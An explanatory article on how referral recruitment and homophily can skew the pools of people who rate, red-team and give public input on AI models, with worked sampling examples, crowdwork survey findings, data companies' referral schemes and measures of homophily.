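# Referral recruitment and homophily in AI rater, red-team and public-input pools

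## Who rates, tests and advises on AI models, and what "representative" can mean

A large language model learns most of what it knows from text, but its developers rely on people to decide how it should behave. Some, called raters, label the model's outputs or compare them and pick the better one. Others try to provoke harmful or faulty behaviour so that the developer can fix it. Still others say what they want from AI or what rules it should follow. The people who do this work for a given system form its pool. Developers often describe a pool as representing their users, a country or sometimes the whole public. Whether it can represent them depends a good deal on how people joined it, which may be through a friend, an online forum, a staffing vendor or a professional contact.

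### Ratings, red teams and public input

A rater usually sees a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. A preference dataset stores each comparison as a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. *Anthropic通过Marlin项目用1000名软件工程师训练Claude Code提升代码质量* (2026), on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, relays a recent example from Business Insider, in which some 1,000 software engineers work on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code through the data-labelling company Snorkel AI. The engineers write a prompt, look at code from two different models, choose the output they prefer and judge whether it meets the details of the request. Two contractors said the pay was $280 for a task of about an hour.

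Developers use these records to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward r(x, y). The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal rewards have an even chance of being chosen. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance is about 73 percent, and if it is higher by 2, about 88 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

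*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers train a model to follow users' questions, collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. This method is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Lambert credits it mostly with shaping style and reflecting tastes that are hard to quantify, while tasks with checkable answers have their own kind of reinforcement learning. Comparisons can also come from AI systems.

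When people supply the comparisons, they make judgments under instructions and time pressure and within a culture, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating these judgments as ground truth. Two reasonable raters can disagree. Suppose 60 percent of a pool prefers answer A to answer B. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of A. If only 40 percent prefers A, the gap is the same size but favours B, and training pushes the language model towards B. The formula has no term for who the raters were. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling comparisons from many people does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the score depends on the sampling scheme as well as on the label model and the loss function.

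A red team has a different job, finding failures. Its members attack the model with requests it should refuse, or work through a dangerous task to learn how far the model will help. A reproducible way of breaking the model counts even if only one person finds it. In the 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that workers from data work platforms carry out preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. For chemical and biological weapons, the company also convened panels of specialists and non-specialists, who probed the model and used a rubric to score how much it added to their abilities. Two of the chemistry experts judged Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third found it a very weak assistant and scored it 0. When specialists differ by that much, the choice of whom to invite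 may matter as much as the rubric.

Public-input exercises ask people about their hopes and fears for AI and the rules they want for it. Over one week in December 2025, an AI interviewer held open-ended conversations with Claude users about how they use AI, what they hope it could make possible and what they fear from it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports answers from 159 countries in 70 languages, and Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page gives the number of participants as nearly 81,000.

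### From a population to a pool

Survey researchers have a vocabulary for how a population narrows to the people who answer. In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) urged AI researchers to borrow from it, arguing that few of them are trained in data collection. The example below introduces the terms with an invented pool.

A company wants to know whether its chatbot's 100,000 adult users prefer short, technical answers or longer, plainer ones. These users are the target population, the people whose views the pool should stand for. The company has e-mail addresses for 80,000 of them, and this list is its sampling frame. If a computer draws 100 names from the list at random, everyone on it has an inclusion probability (the chance of ending up in the pool) of 1 in 800. The other 20,000 users have an inclusion probability of zero. In a probability sample, the researcher knows everyone's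 inclusion probability. These probabilities need not be equal, because the researcher can correct for known differences.

A convenience sample takes whoever is easy to reach. Self-selection occurs when people decide for themselves whether to respond to an open invitation, as in Anthropic's interviews, where the company invited its users and interviewed those who chose to take part. Volunteers are rarely a cross-section of the population. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) cites research, collected for a course, which found that crowdworkers are younger, better educated and poorer than the general population, and spend more time at home and alone. Random samples also suffer from self-selection, because some of the people drawn never reply.

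Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* recounts the standard example of an unrepresentative sample. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* sent ballots to 10 million people, got 2.4 million back, and predicted that Alf Landon would defeat President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won in a landslide. The magazine had taken its names mainly from telephone directories and car registrations, so its list over-represented the wealthy, who favoured Landon. Landon's supporters were also more likely to return the ballots they received.

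Now suppose the chatbot company asks ten members of a programming forum to rate answers instead of drawing names, and each of them brings in nine acquaintances who also use the chatbot. The company gets 100 raters at little cost, but it cannot say how likely any given user was to be included, because that depended on whether the user knew someone on the forum and whether that person thought of them.

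### Why a referred recruit is not a random draw

The forum members do not know a cross-section of the users, mainly because of homophily. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), in *Birds of a Feather*, define it as more frequent contact between similar people than between dissimilar people. They review research on social networks and find that race and ethnicity create the strongest divides, followed in rough order by age, religion, education, occupation and gender. In one national sample of American adults, only 8 percent of those with two or more confidants named someone of another race. Random choice would have produced more than seven times as much mixing.

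None of those measurements of friends and confidants came from an AI rater pool. But McPherson and colleagues draw the general conclusion that whatever travels through social ties tends to stay among similar people. Invitations to rate chatbot answers travel through the same ties.

Group sizes alone produce some likeness between contacts. If a tenth of the users are programmers, random mixing would still make about a tenth of a programmer's contacts programmers. This is called baseline homophily, and any likeness beyond it is called inbreeding homophily. According to the review, even inbreeding homophily does not prove personal preference, since workplaces and clubs sort people as well. The likeness may be in status, meaning traits such as age, education or occupation, or in values, meaning attitudes and beliefs. Likeness in values is awkward for anyone who collects opinions, because a recruit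 can differ from the recruiter in age and sex and still share the recruiter's taste in answers.

When names are drawn at random from a long list, whether the first person is a programmer has almost no effect on the chance that the second is. A referred recruit is in the pool because someone already there knew them, so the recruit's traits, and quite possibly opinions, depend on the recruiter's. People with many contacts are also more likely to be invited than people with few.

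### Three claims in one word

Suppose the company checks its 100 raters and finds that half are under 40 and half are 40 or older, the same split as among its users. It then calls the pool representative. That could mean that the pool matches the population on the traits the company listed, here age, that averages in the pool estimate averages in the population, or that every group the chatbot affects can give its views.

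In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace the confusion over the word "representative" to the 1890s, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer offered his samples as an "approximate miniature" of the population. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word to the sampling method instead of the sample. He called a method representative if it supports sound estimates of population figures, with a statement of their precision. Under this definition, the sample itself may be lopsided as long as the statistician knows the inclusion probabilities.

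The company's pool passes Kiaer's test on age but gives the wrong average. Suppose that in every age group, programmers make up 10 percent of users and 60 percent of raters. Suppose also that 80 percent of programmers prefer the short, technical answer, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. Then 64 percent of raters would prefer that answer, compared with 44 percent of users.

| | Under 40 | Programmers | Prefer the short answer |
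|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 50% | 10% | 44% |
| The pool | 50% | 60% | 64% |

The last column is a weighted average, which is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 40 = 44 for the users and 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64 for the pool. Most users want the longer answer, but a reward model fitted to this pool would score the short one higher. The pool included 60 of 10,000 programmers and 40 of 90,000 other users, so a programmer was 13.5 times as likely to get in, a difference that no check on age could have revealed.

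Matching works when the listed traits correlate with what one wants to measure. Chasalow and Levy repeat a teaching example in which people chosen for having left arms of average length also have right arms of about average length. *Sample representation in the social sciences* defends matching along these lines and counts a sample as representative if it is balanced on all relevant features. That definition is reasonable, but it depends entirely on knowing which features are relevant, and the company checked age because age was easy to check. Salganik would drop the concept. In the section *Who to ask* of *Bit by Bit*, he calls "representativeness" unhelpful and asks instead how the researchers collected the data and whether they can undo the biases when they make estimates.

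Ordinary tests can miss such a fault. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) used real labels on 3,000 tweets to simulate a population with a lenient half, less likely to call a tweet offensive, and a strict half, more likely to do so. They then trained classifiers on pools in which the lenient half outnumbered the strict half by two or three to one. As the difference between the halves grew, the classifiers' predicted probabilities moved further from the true labelling rates, but their F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, stayed close to that of a classifier trained on a balanced pool. The results for hate speech, a rarer label, were unstable. The task was also classification, not preference ranking, so the finding only suggests a possible risk for reward models.

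The claim about voice has to meet a different standard, because a representative sample can leave a small group with little or no say. Say 1 percent of users depend on a screen reader, software that reads text aloud. A perfect random sample of 100 users would include none of them about 37 percent of the time, and when it did include one, that person would have one vote in a hundred. Eckman and colleagues give the example of anti-gay tweets that a straight majority may rate as safe. The company could reserve 20 places for people who use screen readers, but then its raw averages would no longer describe its users. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early paper on training language models from comparisons, made a case for voice when it argued that labellers should include the groups a model will affect. The 21 of its labellers who answered a voluntary survey had varied backgrounds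 but were more likely to be White and American. Chasalow and Levy point out that being present in the data does not give people any control over how it is used.

They conclude that the word "can rarely stand alone". *Surveys Considered Harmful* (2024) raises a similar doubt about surveys in AI, including those that companies base their models' behaviour on.

Some work calls for people with good judgment, whether or not they resemble a population. Chasalow and Levy describe an American farming magazine that in 1862 asked readers in every town to choose a man of good judgment to estimate the local crops, a method the Department of Agriculture soon took up. These reporters were valuable because they were unlike other farmers. In the 1920s, after trouble with accuracy, farmers began to report only on their own farms, so it became important that those farms resembled the rest. The engineers who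 rate Claude Code are like the early crop reporters when they judge whether code works. When they choose which of two working programs people would prefer, they stand in for a wider group, and somebody has to specify that group. Eckman and colleagues asked their course what the target population for data labelling should be, and one answer seems unlikely to fit all tasks.

### Bias and variance

Referral can make an estimate less accurate by increasing its bias or its variance. *Bit by Bit*'s section on total survey error explains both by imagining 1,000 repeats of the same survey. Bias is the difference between the mean of the estimates and the true value, and variance measures how widely the estimates scatter.

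If the company repeatedly drew 100 users at random from the whole population, and all of them replied, the share preferring the short answer would average 44 percent. Roughly two-thirds of the samples would fall within 5 points of that. If the forum route kept bringing in 60 percent programmers, its average would be 64 percent, a bias of 20 points. Recruiting 10,000 raters by the same route would at best reduce the scatter to about half a point, but would leave the bias at 20 points. The *Literary Digest* poll was also biased, despite its 2.4 million ballots.

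Referral also increases variance. When friends agree with one another, a forum member's ninth acquaintance adds little to the first eight, so 100 referred raters provide less information than 100 strangers. The result also depends on who is recruited first. If the company had started with ten nurses, it might have ended with quite a different figure, and a developer who recruits only once can't see how much the figure varies with the starting group.

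A slightly biased pool can have a smaller total error than a small random sample. A common measure of total error is the square root of the squared bias plus the variance. A random sample of 25 users has no bias and a typical error of about 10 points, while a pool with a bias of 3 points and a typical scatter of 4 has a total error of 5. A developer who prefers the biased pool needs grounds for believing that its bias is small. For a referral pool, those grounds have to start with a record of who recruited whom.

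## Finding out how people entered the pool

A record of who recruited whom shows only part of how people enter a pool. They also have to hear of the work, pass the company's checks and stay long enough to supply ratings. Friends and colleagues can influence each of these steps, even when the company believes it recruited only through an open call.

### Open platforms and survey panels

On an open crowdwork platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), anyone with an approved account can take small paid tasks that clients post. To the client, the workers look like a crowd of strangers. Gray, Ali and colleagues (2016), in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, tested that impression on MTurk and three other platforms between 2013 and 2015. They collected 1,364 surveys from workers in India and the United States and interviewed 118 workers in India. A survey posted as a task may attract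 mostly people who like doing surveys, so on MTurk they also attached theirs to image-labelling and e-mail-sorting tasks.

Roughly a quarter of the surveyed MTurk workers had come to the platform because a friend referred them. The share was higher at LeadGenius, a platform for business research. Several interviewees had run into fake job offers, and they trusted a friend's word that MTurk really paid. One woman, the first in her area to find the site, introduced her friends to it.

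Some people also used contacts to get past the sign-up. MTurk turned down one student whose identity papers listed an old address. He bought an account, which was suspended, and then worked through the account of a man he had found on Facebook, who kept 20 percent of the earnings. Checking the details on that account would have identified its owner instead of the student.

Once they have joined, workers depend on an approval score, the percentage of their tasks that clients have accepted. Even a score in the low 90s disqualifies them from most tasks. Newcomers get more rejections because they do not yet know the clients, and one man relied on a childhood neighbour to direct him to reliable ones. People without such help are presumably more likely to drop out, although interviews with current workers cannot show whether this is true.

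The interviews probably overrepresent well-connected workers, because the researchers found some interviewees through other workers and forums. The figure of a quarter comes from the survey, which is less prone to this bias. But the figure describes crowdworkers more than a decade ago, before today's chatbots existed.

Survey panels, which keep a standing list of people willing to take part in studies, also supply raters. Prolific, an online research panel, used to pay members for referring others. It ended the scheme in 2019 after noticing that referrals were creating larger groups of people with the same demographics. The company was describing homophily in its own pool, but it gave no figures.

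Prolific's *Participant sourcing* still names word of mouth and social media as the main ways people arrive, even though the company has dropped its referral bonus. *Prolific's participant pool*, by the company's data analyst Jim Lumsden, had earlier credited word of mouth with all of the first 170,000 accounts. New people join a waitlist, and Prolific invites them according to the supply of and demand for their demographic group. It also occasionally reopens paid referral to find people who meet particular criteria. These measures can balance a panel on age or country, but people in the same group may still know one another and share opinions.

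### Outsourcing firms and expert-data companies

Many developers leave recruitment to an outsourcing firm, so who hears of the work depends on the firm's recruiters and adverts, which the developer may never see. *A hunt for the Snark* (Wang, 2023) summarises a study Wang did with Shivani Kapania and Alex Taylor, based on a survey of 44 machine-learning practitioners and 16 interviews. Many of the practitioners knew little about the people who labelled their data, because a third party had recruited them and legal limits and deadlines made it hard to find out more. When practitioners did select labellers, they often used proxies such as language or location.

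Pay and the supply of work affect who stays. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, where big technology companies get much of this labour through contractors. The median wage was $15 an hour. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent were paid for time without tasks. People who need a steady income have good reason to leave such a job, while those with a second income or no alternative have reason to stay. Nobody seems to have measured how much this changes the make-up of a pool.

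Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes expert-data companies as brokers that supply AI developers with coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. The people who take the work include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, and new graduates with advanced degrees and no job, so a pool of lawyers recruited this way is not a cross-section of the profession. Mercor, one such company, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Applicants do an on-camera interview with an AI, and Mercor advises them to have a complete profile and an up-to-date LinkedIn page. This process might screen out good specialists who value their privacy.

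The resulting pools differ a good deal. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) reports a survey of 914 American workers on Outlier, a platform belonging to the data company Scale AI, which paid for the research. Eighty-four percent had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the American workforce, and 58 percent were women. Their median age was between 35 and 44. The Left (2024), a political group in the European Parliament, published results from 577 questionnaires completed by European microworkers (people who do small online tasks). They too were highly educated, but their median age was 27 and only 41 percent were women. Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues, in *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean*, surveyed 100 crowdworkers in 16 countries because earlier research had concentrated on the United States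 and India. A developer cannot assume that its own raters fit a general profile of data workers. Nor can it tell from a profile alone how much of a pool's makeup is due to who heard of the work and how much to screening and retention.

### Paid referral schemes

Several of these companies pay people to recruit others. Mercor gives the referrer 20 percent of what the recruit earns, until those payments total four times the recruit's first hourly rate. Handshake AI pays 10 percent of the recruit's hourly rate for each hour worked, up to 40 hours, but only if the recruit completes ten hours of paid work within six months of opening an account. For a recruit earning $50 an hour, both schemes pay at most $200, which the referrer receives in full after the recruit has worked 20 hours at Mercor or 40 at Handshake AI. Alignerr, another labelling platform, pays once when the recruit finishes onboarding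 and again after ten hours of labelling, at rates that vary by country.

Under terms like these, a referrer earns money by choosing someone who will pass the screening and keep working, but earns nothing extra for making the pool more varied. This is a paid form of preferential recruitment, the tendency to invite some contacts more readily than others. The companies' advice also encourages it. Outlier tells its contributors to think of colleagues, former classmates and professional contacts. Mercor asks for people with deep expertise, such as doctors, lawyers, senior engineers and Olympiad medallists, and says that referrals of people one has worked with directly are far more likely to succeed. Referrers can also upload a file of their LinkedIn connections. Software then does part of the choosing by picking out those who best match open roles, and the company will write to them if the referrer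 asks.

Referral can also fill gaps in a pool. In CrowdGen's *Refer your friends and earn $20 per referral*, the data company Appen gave priority in May 2026 to recruits aged 50 and above. In CrowdGen's *Egyptian Arabic project referral*, it offered a $25 gift card for each successful recruit, up to six per referrer. Such schemes may well find the older people or dialect speakers a pool lacks, but these recruits will still be acquaintances of people already in it.

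Sometimes the recruiter on record doesn't know the person recruited. Anyone can refer people to Mercor, including those who have never worked for it, and up to 100 people can use a referrer's link in any 30 days. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) lists 350 open roles and discloses that some of its links are referral links, which may earn the job board a commission. People who sign up through such a link have the same recruiter on record, but they may have nothing else in common except reading the same website.

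### Forums, families and neighbours

In the spring of 2014, Gray and colleagues posted a task on MTurk to see how news of it would spread. They paid workers 25 cents to mark their location on a map, then asked them how they had found the task. Of 4,856 responses, 41.3 percent came through an online forum and 36.0 percent through searching the MTurk site. The forum share was 55.4 percent on days when more than 100 workers did the task and 21.8 percent on quieter days. In the forums' archives, the researchers found posts about the task that matched most of the big spikes in traffic.

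The task took less than a minute, so it paid very well by MTurk's standards, and workers had good reason to recommend it. A long or dull rating job might spread less. The researchers acknowledge that the figures may depend on the task, and that the match between posts and spikes does not prove that the posts caused the spikes.

Indian workers were less comfortable on the American forums, whose members often ostracised them, and many used closed Facebook groups instead. One man described a circle of about 150 Facebook friends, some of whom would signal that good work had appeared by ringing and hanging up before the call connected, which was free. Other networks were entirely local. A group of young men in Hyderabad shared information about MTurk when they met at their mosque.

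Some of this help affected workers' answers. A married couple on UHRS, Microsoft's internal crowdwork platform, passed tasks to each other according to who was better at them, and a mother asked her two sons to help her sort search terms. In the survey, about 10 percent of workers said they typically turned to a forum, a friend or a relative when they did not understand a task's instructions. If raters of chatbot answers do the same, two accounts may sometimes reflect one person's judgment.

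### How an open call produces a network sample

Suppose the chatbot company from the earlier example posts 100 rating places on a platform with 10,000 workers, 1,000 of whom read the same forum. Someone mentions the task on the forum, and within an hour half of its readers, 500 people, have seen it. Of the other 9,000 workers, 5 percent, or 450, have found it by searching. If everyone who sees the task is equally likely to take a place, a forum reader is ten times as likely as any other worker to get in, and forum readers get about 53 of the 100 places although they are a tenth of the workforce. The company invited nobody, and its files contain only 100 separate sign-ups.

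Screening and retention then multiply the imbalance:

P(in the pool) = P(hears of it) × P(applies and passes, having heard) × P(stays, having passed)

The programmers' 13.5-fold advantage in the earlier example could, in a larger recruitment drive, build up from much smaller differences:

| | Programmers | Other users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear of the work | 18% | 4% | 4.5 |
| Apply and pass | 50% | 25% | 2 |
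| Stay | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| End up in the pool | 5.4% | 0.4% | 13.5 |

If the company now announced the work to a random selection of users, and nothing else changed, programmers would still be three times as likely as others to end up in the pool. They would make up 25 percent of it, compared with 10 percent of users. Retention also affects how much data each rater contributes, because a rater who works for 40 hours supplies about twenty times as many comparisons as one who leaves after two.

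### How many AI raters came through a referral

No public figure seems to exist for the share of today's AI raters who entered through a referral. The nearest figures are the quarter of MTurk workers in the survey by Gray and colleagues and Lumsden's remark about Prolific's first 170,000 accounts, but neither covers people hired to rate AI models.

The companies could probably report what share of their pools joined through referrals. Mercor includes referral statistics in its weekly announcements to its community, though it tells referrers who ask about conversion rates that there is no definitive rate. The existence of referral bonuses doesn't reveal the share, because a company could run the same scheme whether it brought in 2 percent of the pool or 70 percent.

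### The minimum recruitment record

An organiser who wants to know the answer for its own pool has to collect the information as people enter.

| Item | What to write down | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Source | How the person first heard of the work, with the name of the forum, vendor or advert | Comparing people who came by different routes |
| Recruiter identifier | A code for whoever passed on the news, whether or not a bonus is due | Rebuilding chains of referral |
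| Date | Invitation, sign-up, first and last paid task | Putting referrals in order, spotting bursts, measuring retention |
| Payment for referral | The amount and the conditions | Seeing which recruits were worth inviting |
| Number of eligible contacts | How many people the rater knows who could have joined | Allowing for the better chances of well-connected people |
| Refusals and exclusions | Who declined an invitation, whom the company rejected, and why | Telling the recruiter's choices from the company's |

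A person's degree is the number of eligible contacts they have, and companies are unlikely to collect it unless they make a specific effort. The question used to measure it has to match the target population. For a pool meant to represent a chatbot's adult users, it might be "How many adults do you know personally who use this chatbot?" Raters can answer with a number and don't need to name their friends.

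Companies with referral schemes already hold much of the rest of this information. Mercor's *Expert Referral Program Terms and Conditions* describes the code that ties each candidate to a referrer. Mercor's referrers can follow a recruit's progress from sign-up to payment, and if they vouch for someone, Mercor asks how they know the person. The LinkedIn files would also give Mercor a rough count of contacts. Refusals are harder to track, because a plain link doesn't record who ignores it. However, Prolific keeps a status for invited friends who have not signed up, and CrowdGen's forms ask for the friend's details before anyone sends an invitation.

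Referral-tracking systems exist to settle payments, so a missing code does not mean that nobody referred the person. Mercor credits only the first referrer, and credits nobody for sign-ups beyond the monthly limit. Recruits generally have to claim the link within seven days of creating an account. If a recruit successfully disputes a referral, the company bars that person from any later referral. Somebody who hears of the work from a friend and then types in the web address looks like an independent applicant. The organiser should ask every new rater who told them about the work, and keep the answers separate from the bonus records.

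### Working from an incomplete record

An organiser with recruiter codes and dates can rebuild the referral chains, find the seeds (the people who started them) and calculate what share of the pool came by referral. If nobody asked raters about their contacts, the organiser can still compare recruits with their recruiters, but cannot correct for well-connected people's higher chance of being recruited. The organiser can ask about contacts later if the raters are still available.

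A list of bonuses paid is a poorer substitute because it leaves out recruits who left early. Suppose Ana refers Ben to a company that pays a referral bonus once the recruit has worked ten hours, and Ben refers Chloe. Ben leaves after six hours and Chloe stays. Ana gets no bonus, so the chain appears to begin with Ben. If Ben also closed his account and forfeited the bonus for Chloe, she appears to have joined without a referral.

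If the only surviving record is where each person was recruited, the organiser can compare forum recruits with people who answered an advert, but cannot trace any referral chain. Sign-up dates alone can still show a burst of new members, which the organiser can then try to match with forum posts, as Gray and colleagues did. After a wave of attention on TikTok, Prolific told researchers in *We recently went viral on TikTok* that they could temporarily filter participants by the date they joined. This filter separates newcomers from earlier members, but doesn't show who told whom about the platform.

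If no record exists, the organiser can ask current raters how they heard of the work. They may misremember, and the survey will miss people who have left and everyone the company rejected. Missing the rejected applicants matters even when the referral chains are complete. If a company accepts only people with doctorates, every recruit will match their recruiter on education, whoever the recruiter's friends are.

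## Measuring whether recruits resemble their recruiters

Screening can make every recruit match their recruiter, and even without screening, some would match by chance. A measure of homophily therefore has to compare the number of matches with the number expected if the same people were paired at random.

### Counting mixed friendships

Suppose the chatbot company maps the friendships among its 100 raters, 60 of whom are programmers, and finds 100 friendships. If being a programmer had nothing to do with who knew whom, the share of friendships joining a programmer to someone else would be about

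2q(1 − q)

where q is the programmers' share of the pool. The formula adds the chance that the first friend is a programmer and the second is not, q(1 − q), to the chance of the reverse. With q = 0.6 it gives 0.48, so the company should expect about 48 mixed friendships. If it finds only 24, like is associating with like.

This cross-group test doesn't show which group keeps to itself. The homophily index H looks at one group at a time:

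H = contacts that group members have inside the group ÷ all contacts that group members have

Suppose 50 of the 76 unmixed friendships are between two programmers and 26 are between two other raters. Each of the 50 counts once for each friend, so 100 of the programmers' 124 contacts are programmers and H is 0.81. For the other raters, H is 52/76, or 0.68. Both figures are well above the groups' shares of the pool, which are 0.6 and 0.4.

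H means little without that comparison because it includes baseline homophily, the likeness that group sizes alone produce. H also gives more weight to people with many contacts. A variant, R, averages each person's in-group fraction, so someone with two contacts counts as much as someone with 200.

None of these measures explains why similar people are connected. Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, followed a large university community over time. Very similar pairs were more likely than average to form new ties, but shared settings and mutual friends heavily restricted whom people could get to know. Programmers may therefore have a high H only because they all read the same forum.

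### The network among Mechanical Turk workers

Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, applied these measures to MTurk. In August and September 2015 they posted a ten-minute task that paid $1. Each worker chose a nickname, answered questions about themselves, and swapped nicknames with any other workers they knew. To record a tie, a worker had to type in the other person's nickname, which made invented ties unlikely. The task drew 10,354 workers, roughly everyone active on the site at the time.

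Only 1,389 of the workers, or 13.4 percent, had a recorded tie to another worker. Half of these had no more than two contacts, while one had 321. Of the 5,268 ties, 89.9 percent were between people who talked through forums, and 86.2 percent were between people who talked only there. The true network was probably denser, because workers could know each other without swapping nicknames, although the task may also have prompted a few new acquaintances.

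The table gives the results for forums and for the two main countries, counting only workers who had at least one tie.

| Group | Share of connected workers (q) | H | Mixed ties expected | Mixed ties observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's HITsWorthTurkingFor | 48% | 0.70 | 50% | 30% |
| MTurkGrind | 28% | 0.65 | 41% | 23% |
| TurkerNation | 14% | 0.62 | 25% | 18% |
| MTurkForum | 23% | 0.28 | 36% | 25% |
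| Facebook groups | 10% | 0.45 | 18% | 17% |
| United States | 86% | 0.94 | 25% | 11% |
| India | 13% | 0.58 | 25% | 11% |

To test whether such gaps could be due to chance, the researchers kept the network fixed, randomly reassigned forum membership 1,000 times and counted how often this produced as few mixed ties as they had observed. For the Facebook groups, the p-value was 0.36, so the gap could be due to chance, even though 45 percent of Facebook users' contacts were also on Facebook, compared with 10 percent of connected workers.

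The cross-group test missed this for two reasons. First, Yin and colleagues point out that people who don't use Facebook groups have no reason to know one another, so half of the expected pattern is absent. Second, the published figures imply that Facebook users had about 12 contacts each, compared with an average of 7.6. The formula 2q(1 − q) assumes that each group's share of ties matches its share of people, but a group with more ties than that will have many outside contacts even when it strongly favours its own members.

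Among the Indian workers, H was 0.58 but R was 0.78, so the best-connected had more foreign contacts than the rest. A company that recruited through those few people would get a more mixed pool than one that recruited through a typical Indian worker.

Workers also tended to know others with similar experience on the site, but the effect was small, with 81 percent of ties crossing experience groups compared with an expected 84 percent. Contacts tended to do the same types of task, except transcription. The researchers found no strong, consistent homophily by age, gender or education.

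That result is surprising because McPherson and colleagues found age and education among the stronger divides in ordinary social life. One possible reason is that people on a forum often cannot see each other's age or schooling. A company that checked only demographics could have drawn all its raters from one forum without noticing. Such a check would also miss shared preferences and habits. In *The Dynamics of Networks and Homophily*, Jackson, Nei and colleagues report homophily among students in risk preferences, altruism and study habits, weaker than for fixed traits but still significant.

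The MTurk data are more than eleven years old. They describe who talked to whom, not who recruited whom, and the workers were not rating chatbots. An expert-data company that asks people to refer former classmates and colleagues may well get strong homophily by age and education. It is safer for a company to run these tests on recruitment source, country, experience and usual work as well as on demographics. It should already have much of that information in its recruitment records.

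The 13.4 percent figure might also understate how much the network matters for a small job. Connected workers found the task earlier than isolated ones, and those who found it earliest tended to have more contacts. If a company's 100 places fill within an hour, connected workers are likely to take more than their share. Yin and colleagues warn clients that the workers they recruit are not an independent sample of the people active on the site.

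### A recruitment table and its second eigenvalue

Few companies will ever have a map of their raters' friendships, but many could compile a table of referrals. Suppose half of the chatbot's users use it mainly for work and half mainly at home, and the company has records of 200 referrals:

| Recruiter | Recruits who use it for work | Recruits who use it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it for work | 90 | 10 |
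| Uses it at home | 10 | 90 |

Each group refers its own members 90 percent of the time. To see what this does to a chain of referrals, let x be the share of work users in one wave of recruits. If everyone brings in the same number of people, the share in the next wave is

0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x

A chain that starts with only work users (x = 1) and one that starts with only home users (x = 0) differ by 100 percentage points at the start. After one wave, the shares of work users are 90 and 10 percent. Each wave reduces the difference to 0.8 of its previous value, so it is 80 points after one wave, 64 after two, and still about 11 after ten.

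This factor is the second eigenvalue, λ₂, of the table once each row is written as proportions. If the two groups refer their own members with probabilities a and b, the general rule for the next wave is

ax + (1 − b)(1 − x) = (1 − b) + (a + b − 1)x

so the difference between any two chains shrinks by a factor of a + b − 1. Matrix algebra gives the same answer. The rows each add up to 1, which means that one eigenvalue is always 1. The two eigenvalues of a two-by-two table add up to the sum of its diagonal, here a + b. The other eigenvalue must therefore be

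λ₂ = a + b − 1 = 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8

A value near 1 means that the starting group's influence fades very slowly along the chain, which affects both the bias remaining from the choice of seeds and the variance of any estimate.

The company needs both rows of the table to detect homophily, because a group can refer its own members 90 percent of the time without it. Programmers make up 10 percent of the chatbot's users. If everyone recruited at random from all users, programmers would refer programmers 10 percent of the time and other users would refer other users 90 percent of the time. Then λ₂ would be 0.1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0, and the mix of programmers and other users among recruits would not depend on the seeds after a single wave.

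The calculation assumes that a referral depends only on the recruiter's own group and that both groups recruit equally well. It also treats the recorded rates as exact, although rates based on 20 referrals could easily be off by several percentage points in either direction.

### Whom people know and whom they invite

Work users might refer other work users because they know few home users, or because they know plenty but don't invite them. The first reason is homophily in their network of acquaintances, and the second is preferential recruitment, a choice they make within that network, but a referral table doesn't separate the two.

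Take a work user with ten contacts who also use the chatbot, and who invites one of them. If nine of the ten are work users and the choice is random, the recruit is a work user 90 percent of the time. If only seven are work users, the same result requires favouritism. Let φ be how many times as readily the recruiter invites a given work user as a given home user. Then

7φ / (7φ + 3) = 0.9, so φ = 27/7, or about 3.9

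With five work users among the ten contacts, φ would have to be 9. If home users' contacts and choices mirror those of work users, each of these combinations gives the same referral table and a λ₂ of 0.8.

Much of the research on this problem comes from respondent-driven sampling (RDS), a survey method in which participants recruit their peers under recorded rules and researchers adjust their estimates to account for how recruitment works. Public health researchers use it to reach groups for which no list exists, such as drug users. Participants usually get a few numbered coupons to pass on and a small payment for each person who comes in with one.

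Crawford, Aronow and colleagues (2015), in *Identification of homophily and preferential recruitment in respondent-driven sampling*, proved that the records of an ordinary RDS study are not enough to determine either homophily or preferential recruitment, except in networks of an unrealistically simple shape. They define homophily as the correlation, across pairs of people, between having a tie and sharing a trait. Preferential recruitment is the difference between how often recruits match their recruiters and how often they would match if recruiters chose at random from their contacts who had not yet joined. Calculating either one requires data on the contacts whom nobody recruited.

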